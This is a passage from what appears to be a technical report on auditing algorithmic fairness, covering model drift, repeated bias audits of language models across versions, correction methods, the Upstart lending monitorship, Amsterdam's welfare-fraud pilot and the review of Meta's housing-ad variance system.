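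Davis and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. They tested many trends without formally correcting for multiple comparisons, though they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. Even this large dataset was too small to follow every group. It contains 19,688 operations on Asian and Pacific Islander patients from 2014 to 2023, or about 500 a quarter. At the overall pneumonia rate of 2.3%, about 12 of those would be pneumonia cases, so the researchers compared only Black and white patients.

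### Moving a model to a new hospital

The people a model is used on can also change when a new client adopts it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well fairness holds up after such a change. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute, the training method and its settings. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

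Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. For one lung condition, with patients compared by age, the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For another condition, with patients compared by combinations of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and only weakly positive in three more.

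A model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at rates only 0.1 points apart. When the researchers applied it to the Boston images, the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

A provider's audit of its tool at one client is therefore weak evidence about the next client. For auditors who must choose among models without data from the new site, Yang and colleagues found that picking the models whose internal data revealed least about patients' demographic groups led to smaller gaps at new sites than picking the models with the smallest gaps at the old site.

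### When a tool's decisions change the data

Some drift comes from the system itself. Suppose the chain hires any type of applicant that its tool rates as at least 40% likely to do the job well, and retrains the tool every year on the people it hired. The tool rates people returning from a long career break at 30%, although the true figure is 50%. The chain hires none of them, so it gets no new data about them and the estimate stays at 30%. The tool rates another type of applicant at 50%, although the true figure is 30%. The chain hires these people, many do badly, and retraining corrects the estimate.

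Mistakes in an applicant's favour thus tend to get corrected, while mistakes against an applicant can last indefinitely. If more women than men have taken career breaks, the resulting gap will persist too, and an alarm that detects only changes will miss it because it looks stable. Accepting some rejected applicants at random, as the previous section suggested, would break the loop.

Applicants also react to decisions. If experienced people in group B hear that the chain keeps turning them down, they may apply elsewhere, and group B's mix could move towards the 10/90 split in the earlier example. The calculation would attribute 12 points of the fall to the mix, even though the tool's past decisions had changed the mix. To test for this, an auditor needs to know whether people the tool rejected apply again less often than similar people it accepted. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to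 Algorithmic Fairness* warns that such cycles can perpetuate unfairness even when the model was designed to be fair and never changes.

### When the provider changes the model

Most models change. The lender Upstart updated its model before its outside monitor had finished an analysis, as the next section describes. Employers who build tools on a commercial language model have even less control over changes, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the employer only sends requests to it by name.

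Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two ways such a model can change. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider alters how it runs, for instance by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. Anthropic's redeployment of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 was version drift, because it added a new filter but kept the same underlying model. Google's decision in October 2026 to redirect requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash was product drift.

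To see what this does to an audit, Facchini repeated one over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total. Each request gave a language model a pitch for a start-up and a founder's profile, and asked whether to invest and how much. The profiles combined two sexes, six origins with three names for each sex, three countries, and an elite or a less prestigious university, such as Harvard or the University of Utah. That makes 216 profiles, and every model judged each of them 25 times per pitch. The three waves were:

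- September 2025: four models, one pitch, 21,600 requests;
- September 2026: six models, the same pitch, 32,400 requests;
- October 2026: six models, six pitches, 194,400 requests.

By the second wave, three of the original four models were no longer available in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, and in October OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down in January 2027.

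GPT-4.1 still offered more to founders from elite universities, but the average premium fell from €16,950 in 2025 to €12,966 a year later, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts offered. A premium of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over white American ones disappeared. The prompts were identical to the last character, so they cannot explain the difference.

It is less certain that the model's biases changed. A joint test of all nine effects was significant (p = 0.005), but no single change was significant after correction when Facchini treated the 36 names, rather than the thousands of requests, as the sample. That is the right test for conclusions about founders in general, because repeating the same names adds no new ones. When Facchini ran GPT-4.1 again five weeks later, the premium was 0.38, which suggests the difference over the year was more than ordinary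 variation. However, the 2025 responses do not identify the model that produced them, so Facchini cannot tell version drift from a silent replacement.

### What carried over to the successors

The elite-university premium appeared in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, across five providers. Its size and form varied widely, including between the original models and their successors. The first figure in each cell is in standard deviations, and the second is the average difference in euros.

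| Provider | Original model | Successor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 (€12,966) | 0.34 (€24,987) |
| Google | 0.42 (€32,141) | 0.41 (€21,051) |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (€31,421) | 0.77 (€75,055) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (€24,084) | 0.51 (€19,691) |

For OpenAI and Mistral, the gap in euros and the gap in standard deviations moved in opposite directions. The amounts offered by Mistral's successor model varied much less than those of the earlier model, so a smaller gap in euros became a larger one in standard deviations. An auditor who compares versions needs to report both measures.

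When a successor replaced the DeepSeek model, the advantage for elite founders mostly shifted from how much money they received to whether they were funded at all. The old model's funding rate was 7 percentage points higher for elite founders than for others, and it gave funded elite founders €30,435 more than other funded founders. With the new model, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank to €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

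The pattern of effects differed significantly between the original model and its successor for all four providers. Only the OpenAI models were run on the same day. The other pairs were run a year apart, so those comparisons cannot separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the delay. After correction across all four pairs, only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remained significant.

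Some models also varied a lot over short periods. The premium for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 0.27 in the first half of one run and 0.42 in the second, and five weeks later it was 0.17 overall. When a model varies this much within a run, a single audit run gives an unreliable figure even on the day of the audit.

Facchini concludes that the bias is a lasting property of the whole class of models, but that evidence of it covers only one model on one date and goes out of date. Facchini formed this theory after collecting the first two waves of data, so those waves can illustrate it but not confirm it. Before the third wave, Facchini predicted that the premium would appear with every pitch. It appeared in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

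The study used the education premium because it is large enough to track over time. Education is not a protected attribute, and Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair. The results for sex and origin matter more for discrimination law, but they are less certain because each origin had only three names per sex and nobody checked how people or models perceive those names. The firmest finding is that three of the four models disappeared, and it does not depend on which bias an auditor measures.

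### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documents of the five providers and Together AI. The minimum notice these companies promise before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of the promised six. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

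Providers announce replacements on their websites, but version drift often has no published date. OpenAI says that changes to its infrastructure a few times a year can alter the output of the same model, and an auditor cannot look up when such a change last happened. An employer that runs an openly available model on its own computers does not face this problem in the same form, because it decides when the model changes.

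### What restricted updates can guarantee

An audit result could stay valid for longer if the model's owner promised to switch only to certain kinds of model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) analyzes what such a promise would allow. The owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and declares the set of models it might use next. The auditor estimates the gap in selection rates, then looks for models in the declared set that have the same gap, within a tolerance. The owner can switch to any of these without changing the audited result.

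In a weak audit, finding one such model is enough. A strong audit has to find all of them. For a weak audit of a finite set of F models, with tolerance ε and a permitted failure rate δ, the number of decisions needed is of the order of:

(18/ε²) × ln(8F/δ)

With 1,000 possible models, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a failure rate of 5%, this comes to about 86,000 decisions. With a million models it is about 136,000, so a much longer list adds relatively few decisions. These are worst-case figures. In experiments on COMPAS data and school records, the owner replaced a simple formula with a neural network or a set of decision trees, and 1,000 decisions gave estimates within about 2.3 and 0.8 points.

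If the owner can switch to any model, no sample is large enough to ensure that the audit result still holds, because the new model could match the old one on everyone in the sample and treat everyone else differently. Yan and Zhang earlier avoided this problem by requiring the new model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of test cases. Ajarra and Basu object that a set large enough to protect the result would prevent almost any change to the model.

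Their guarantee has limits too. It preserves the gap even if the gap is unlawful. It covers changes in the model but not in the applicants, so the chain's campaign among school-leavers could still lower the impact ratio to 0.73. It also depends on the owner declaring its options in advance, which the providers in Facchini's study do not do. The approach therefore suits a lender that updates its own scoring formula better than an employer that rents a language model.

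### Re-auditing by calendar or by trigger

New York City requires a bias audit of hiring tools every year. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce and eventually catches every kind of change. But if a provider replaces a model at a random point in the year, the old result stays in use for six more months on average.

Facchini proposes re-auditing when the model changes, for example after a retirement notice or a redirection. Providers would have to announce these changes and state in every response which version produced it. This would catch replacements quickly, but it would miss unannounced changes and drift in the applicant pool. An auditor therefore needs to run a full re-audit after each known replacement and check the live data regularly in between.

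A stored set of test applications can cover much of what remains. Suppose the auditor runs 500 applications from each group through the tool every week. After a silent change, the tool rejects 30 of group B's applications that it used to accept and accepts 10 that it used to reject, while group A's results stay the same. Group B's selection rate has fallen by 4 points, and McNemar's test gives:

(|30 − 10| − 1)² / (30 + 10) ≈ 9.0

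That is well above the 3.84 needed for significance, so the auditor could order a full re-audit within days. Before relying on this test, the auditor has to run the same model version several times to measure how much its answers vary between runs, and allow for false alarms from weekly testing. The auditor also has to update the stored applications as the real applicants change.

Live decisions accumulate too slowly to do this alone. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began redirecting requests for it on 8 October, eight weeks later. In that time, an employer with 50 minority applicants a month would have gathered about 90 decisions on them. By the earlier calculations, that is roughly enough to detect a 15-point gap but far too few for a 5-point one. The auditor could pool decisions from successive versions, provided tests on the stored applications show that each group's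 treatment stays the same from one version to the next.

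## What corrections auditors suggest and what happens when they are tried

A monitoring service that confirms a gap usually suggests a way to close it. The impact ratio alone is a poor guide to whether the suggestion helped anyone. Suppose a tool selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and each group has 1,000 applicants. If the employer makes the test harder for group A until its rate is also 40%, the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 1.0. But this change, known as levelling down, means that 200 fewer people in group A are selected and nobody in group B benefits.

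The employer could instead raise group B's rate to 60%, which adds 200 interviews, or invite 50% of each group, which moves 100 invitations from group A to group B. The ratio is 1.0 in all three cases, so a report on a correction needs to state how many people in each group gained and lost.

### The main corrections and what they need

Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. In the supermarket chain's training data, 480 of the 800 employees in group A and 80 of the 200 in group B have the "good hire" label. The usual method gives each record this weight:

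weight = share of records in the group × share with the label / share with both

Good hires in group B get a weight of 0.20 × 0.56 / 0.08 = 1.4, and good hires in group A get 0.80 × 0.56 / 0.48 ≈ 0.93. The other employees get weights of about 0.73 in group B and 1.1 in group A. Good hires then make up 56% of the weighted total in both groups, so an input that only indicates someone's group no longer helps to predict the label.

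Reweighting would not identify the 40 good employees in group B whom managers overlooked in the earlier example. Their records would still count as failures, only with less weight. To correct the labels, the chain would have to ask other managers to rate the same employees again.

A fairness constraint changes the goal of training. Instead of minimising error alone, the software minimises:

error rate + λ × gap between groups

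The provider chooses λ. Suppose one model has an error rate of 20% and a gap of 15 points, and another has an error rate of 21% and a gap of 5 points. If λ is above 0.1, the software picks the second model, accepting one more point of error to remove ten points of the gap. With either reweighting or constraints, the gap can reopen if new applicants differ from the people in the training data.

Changing the cut-off is quicker because it doesn't require retraining the model. Dropping an input often achieves little. For example, the lender that deleted postcodes raised its impact ratio only from 0.72 to 0.77. Two models can be almost equally accurate and still reject different people, so a model search trains many versions with different inputs and settings, then keeps those with smaller disparities.

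| Correction | Retraining needed? | Whose group must be known or estimated? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | People in the training data |
| Fairness constraint | Yes | People in the training data |
| One new cut-off for everyone | No | A sample, to measure the result |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | No | Every new applicant |
| Dropping inputs | Yes | A sample, to measure the result |
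| Searching many models | Yes, many times | A sample, to compare the models |

Some providers instead adjust results while the system runs, as Meta does with the delivery of housing advertisements.

### Legal limits on using protected attributes

An employer could produce any impact ratio it wanted by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but US law largely forbids this. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

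Credit law leads to a similar result. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the first of four reports from the law firm's monitoring of the lender, explains that treating people differently based on protected class is disparate treatment even when the intention is benign. The same applies to using a close proxy, which lawyers often understand as an input that is predictive solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic.

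Correcting the next version of a tool is legally safer than overturning results that applicants already have. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Court held that an employer may do this only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

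Reweighting, constraints and model searches use data on people's groups only during development. The finished model doesn't receive an applicant's group, so two people with identical inputs get identical scores. That makes these corrections easier to defend, though opponents can still object that someone chose the model partly for its effect on each group. In the EU, a correction that uses ethnicity must also meet the conditions of Article 4a described earlier.

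### What Upstart's monitor tested

Upstart runs a lending platform whose models assess applicants for loans that banks and investors fund. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities. Upstart disputed this, but in December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint Relman Colfax as monitor. Relman Colfax's second report (2021) sets out the tests, its third report (2022) describes an alternative model, and its final report (2024) explains why the parties could not agree on using such models.

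Upstart made two corrections before the testing began. It started grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes instead of their students' average admission-test scores. It also began to compare colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group only with each other. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. The model then treats a college in the first set whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college in the second set whose graduates earn $55,000, because each is 10% above its set's average. The monitor tested only the corrected model, so it could not determine whether these changes helped.

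Upstart's model first predicts the risk that a borrower will default or repay early. A second program turns the prediction into an interest rate, and a third declines anyone whose rate exceeds the maximum of every eligible lender. The monitor estimated applicants' race with BISG, using the resulting probabilities as weights instead of applying a cut-off, and looked for alternatives when an impact ratio fell below 0.90. It chose a stricter threshold than four-fifths (0.80) partly because a lender can alter and retest an automated model more easily than an employer can replace a hiring exam.

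Black applicants' approval rates fell below that threshold in all three quarters the monitor reviewed, from early 2021 to early 2022. No other group it tested fell below 0.90. The exact ratios are confidential. The true gap may be larger than the monitor's estimate, since weighting understated such gaps in the mortgage study described earlier. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but these differences were below the monitor's threshold.

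Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitor likewise said that it often finds a disparity for at least one group in other lenders' models, and that the finding alone did not establish a violation.

### The search for close proxies

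The monitor next checked whether any of Upstart's inputs was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. It trained separate models to predict these characteristics from the inputs and found that no single input was a meaningful predictor of race or national origin. For sex, the best of these models had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for guessing from the proportions of men and women. The monitor judged this improvement too small to matter and found that no single input stood out.

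For age, by contrast, the inputs raised the F1 score for identifying borrowers aged 62 or over from 0.06 to 0.56. The monitor therefore retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the inputs that best predicted age. Removing those inputs had a small but statistically significant effect on the performance of at least one of the two models. Within a single age group, an input cannot help merely by separating old from young, so the monitor concluded that these inputs were not solely proxies for age.

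Upstart still agreed to limit their influence by capping some values. For example, a lender might treat every account older than ten years as ten years old. US credit law is also more lenient about age and lets lenders count it in favour of an older applicant.

Relman Colfax cautioned that the tests could not rule out proxies the model builds internally by combining inputs. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence about individual inputs but much weaker evidence about the combinations of weak signals described earlier.

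### The alternative model and the update that overtook it

The monitor's software retrained Upstart's model on many combinations of its existing inputs and retuned its settings. The monitor would recommend a new version only if it performed about as well as the existing model, passed the usual validation checks and did not create or worsen a serious disparity for another group.

These conditions depend on ignoring very small gaps. Relman Colfax gives a hypothetical example in which an alternative raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor would have to reject the alternative if every statistically significant decline counted, but it could be acceptable with a threshold of 0.90.

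Two of the versions it found are worth comparing. The error score combines mistakes about default and early repayment, and a higher score is worse.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
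| Ability to identify defaulters | About the same | Misses more of them, but wrongly labels fewer people who would repay |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete, so the comparison no longer applied to the model in use. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart run the same search on its new model and on later updates.

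### How much accuracy a lender may lose

Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It rejected the rule for deciding when an alternative performs well enough, and neither side persuaded the other. Invented error scores for two models on the same five sets of borrowers can illustrate the dispute.

| Set of borrowers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
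|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 970 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,030 | 1,000 |
| Alternative | 974 | 996 | 1,005 | 1,014 | 1,036 | 1,005 |

The monitor looks at how much the existing model's score varies. The standard error of the average score is 10 points, the same as the monitor found for Upstart's real model. The monitor accepts an alternative within 10 points of the average, so this one passes. The monitor reasons that Upstart already accepts this much uncertainty whenever it launches a model.

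Upstart compares the models on each set. The alternative is worse every time, by 4 to 6 points. The standard error of the average difference is about 0.4, so the loss is clearly real and the alternative fails. Upstart argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the lenders and investors who supply its capital are highly sensitive to errors about risk.

Upstart is right that the alternative in this example is worse. A difficult set of borrowers raises both models' errors, so variation between sets doesn't account for the difference. But a real loss can be too small to matter, and with enough data Upstart's test would reject an alternative for almost any loss. The existing model also has an advantage because its developers optimised it for the score that both sides use. Relman Colfax warned that a search that rarely leads to a change risks "simply becoming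 window-dressing".

The monitor's rule also has a weakness, because the permitted loss shrinks as the number of test sets grows, even if the lender's needs stay the same. Using 15 sets would have cut the permitted loss from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would still have narrowly passed.

To find out whether small losses persist, the monitor trained two simpler models on loans from before December 2018. The less discriminatory one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. That supports the monitor's position, though the test was flawed because the monitor had used later data to choose which inputs to remove and had repayment records only for people who had received loans.

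Expected profit is a more direct measure of what a lender loses. Under Model 2, lenders and investors would make about 3.6% less, while Upstart would earn more in fees. The monitor conceded that a court might count the lower profit against Model 2. It also pointed out that the estimate assumes the existing model's predictions are correct, although that model overpredicted defaults, and that the estimate leaves out people the existing model rejected who would have repaid.

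The law did not settle how well a less discriminatory alternative must perform. Under the official commentary on federal credit rules, the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while the housing department's rule required only that it serve the lender's interests. Some lenders already accept a drop of up to 5% in a common accuracy measure. The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

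### How the monitorship ended

Upstart told the monitor it had developed a better search method based on adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks the first for disparities and feeds the results back into training. Because of the operating cost, Upstart planned to use this method on disparate impact only when the impact ratio fell below 0.80, and to keep an older method for most cases between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new method throughout but did not validate the new method.

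In Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), an Upstart executive said that the company's own measures "achieve the same fairness objectives" as the monitor's. The monitor had not verified this claim. The executive also said that the monitor had confirmed there were no pricing disparities, but the monitor had found some and judged them too small to pursue.

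None of the four reports shows that the approval ratio for Black applicants later rose above 0.90. The monitorship improved Upstart's testing and gave the public an unusually detailed account of a lender's methods, but no public evidence shows that it closed the approval gap.

### Unequal effect in US law since 2025

The deadlock mattered legally because federal credit rules then recognised disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, NCLC reports. The CFPB's April 2026 rule, described earlier, did this for credit by deleting an "effects test" that had been in its regulation since 1977. Congress.wiki's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) reproduces the official summary, in which the bureau says the changes clarify the statute's obligations.

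Other federal bodies have made similar changes:

- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department will treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.
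- The health department issued a final rule ending the use of disparate impact under Title VI, which bars race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

None of these changes repeals a statute, and the employment and housing claims described earlier remain available. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the credit statute. A second lawsuit now seeks to overturn the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. States including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

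The CFPB's rule also limits a legal way to openly help disadvantaged groups. US credit law permits "special purpose credit programs", which lend to people who would otherwise get worse terms or no loan. During the deadlock, Upstart proposed one that would offer lower rates to traditionally disadvantaged applicants, based on their census tracts. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it but took no view on its merits. The rule prohibits or restricts programs that select people by characteristics such as race or sex, according to Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations*.

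Federal law now gives a lender in Upstart's position much less reason to adopt something like Model 2 for personal loans. It still bans disparate treatment, so a correction that uses race directly is as risky as before.

### Amsterdam's welfare model and its reweighting

Amsterdam tested a correction on live decisions. The city built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, so a mistaken flag can be distressing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a higher share of applications with errors.

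Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results of an investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam's fraud model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded nationality, sex and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the main story from the same investigation. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

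The first version gave these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

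The first three measures show bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but a city could also achieve it by levelling down, which here would mean investigating more innocent Dutch people.

In a trial on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city found roughly the opposite pattern among its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

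The data team then reweighted the training records, giving less weight to non-Western applicants labelled as needing investigation and more to those labelled as not needing it. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal. But the difference between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and the model became more biased against full-time parents, a group the city had not examined.

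### What the live pilot showed

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in 2023. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low. This is plausible because cases needing investigation were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the cut-off could have fixed the excess, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction.

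Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, which is in line with the first version's figures. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, and the difference would have a z value of about 1.8, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. A pilot of this size was too small to firmly establish or rule out a bias that large.

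The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and wanted about 12 more months of testing. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot instead. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

People involved still disagree about that decision. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had argued before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had opposed the whole project as disproportionate because only about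 3% of applications were fraudulent.

De Zwart was right about the limits of the correction, as the results for parents show. Berkers's point is also sound, because stopping a biased model reduces bias only if its replacement is fairer. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

### When an auditor judges its own correction

An auditor that suggests a correction has an interest in finding that it worked. A commercial service that sells both monitoring and corrections would damage its reputation by reporting a failure, and might lose the client. It can also choose a flattering measure without falsifying anything. The reweighting in Amsterdam would have looked like a success if judged by the share of each group wrongly flagged, but a setback if judged by the share of flags that were wrong.

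Upstart's monitor had a milder form of this conflict. The agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) describes the monitor as neutral and independent, although Upstart was to sign the contract with it. The monitor designed the search, wrote the rule for accepting alternatives and ran the experiment that supported the rule. Upstart had financial reasons to prefer a stricter rule. The public reports omit the impact ratios, so outsiders cannot calculate how much Model 2 would have helped Black applicants.

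The failure of Amsterdam's correction came to light even though the data team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. The city had decided before the pilot to judge the model on bias and effectiveness, and staff checked the flagged applications. The city later ran further analyses for the journalists, who had to trust the totals it sent them. Public information about the correction was less reliable. As of its last change in September 2025, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use but still includes the earlier claims that it treats most groups more equally and assesses applications better than staff do.

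Rules on auditors' independence, covered in a later section, address part of this problem. Before anyone applies the correction, a client can also ask the auditor to write down which measure and groups the check will use and when it will take place, then have someone else run the check on new applicants.

That check can take months. Suppose a correction reduces the supermarket chain's gap in invitation rates from 15 percentage points to 5. With 50 minority applicants a month, the chain would need about eight months of decisions from before the change and eight from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If a service reports an improvement after only one month, it is probably noise.

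## How auditors verify a monitoring tool

Monitoring software can have faults of its own. It may divide by the wrong total, lose a batch of applications or use a setting that happens to conceal a gap. An auditor can look for such faults with five checks, usually in this order:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the measures | Whether the arithmetic is right | Whether the counts behind it are right |
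| Run synthetic data with a known gap | Whether the software finds that gap | Whether real records reach the software intact |
| Vary the settings | How much the verdict depends on a choice | Which choice is correct |
| Trace missing records | How many people drop out, and where | How the system treated people it never recorded |
| Compare with a test the firm does not control | Whether the verdict agrees with outside evidence | Whether the result holds beyond the cases tested |

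### Meta's housing advertisements

Public reviews of Meta's housing advertisements illustrate most of these checks. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of breaking the Fair Housing Act by using algorithms that relied partly on protected characteristics to choose which users would receive housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. According to the Justice Department's web page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* (2025), Meta had to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act, and developed a Variance Reduction System (VRS).

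Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works. Whenever a user could see an advertisement, Meta runs an automatic auction among the advertisements aimed at that user and ranks them by:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Meta usually sets the bid for the advertiser, within the advertiser's budget. VRS regularly measures who has seen a housing ad, then raises or lowers the ad's bids to bring that audience closer to the mix of people who could have seen it.

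The settlement calls the difference between these two mixes the variance, which is not the same thing as variance in statistics. Meta calculates it from impressions, each of which is one display of an advertisement to a user. The potential impressions are all the advertisements, of any kind, that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. Eligible users are those who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and saw at least one advertisement in that time. The actual impressions are displays of the housing advertisement itself. Then:

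variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of potential impressions − share of actual impressions|

Here is the calculation for an invented advertisement:

| | White | Hispanic | African American | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of potential impressions | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of actual impressions | 66% | 13% | 10% | 11% |
| Difference in points | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The differences add up to 14 points, and the variance is half that, or 7%. This means 7% of the impressions would have to go to other groups for the two mixes to match.

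Coverage is the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is at or below a limit. The settlement uses two limits, 5% and 10%. The invented advertisement meets the 10% limit, although African American users received a third fewer impressions than they would have in proportion to their share of the potential audience. Variance adds up the differences across all groups, so it can stay low even when one small group receives far fewer impressions than its share.

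### Recomputing the figures

Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as reviewer and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published on 30 October, covers advertisements that finished running between May and August 2024. Meta supplied a table with one row per advertisement, showing the advertisement's potential and actual impressions by sex and estimated race. Guidehouse used these counts to recalculate every variance, and then recalculated the coverage.

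The next table gives the results for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. The January to April figures come from Guidehouse's previous review, published in June 2024.

| Measure and limit | Required coverage | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% variance | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% variance | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% variance | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
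| Estimated race, 5% variance | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including the slightly higher targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. The reviewer's figures matched Meta's to one decimal place.

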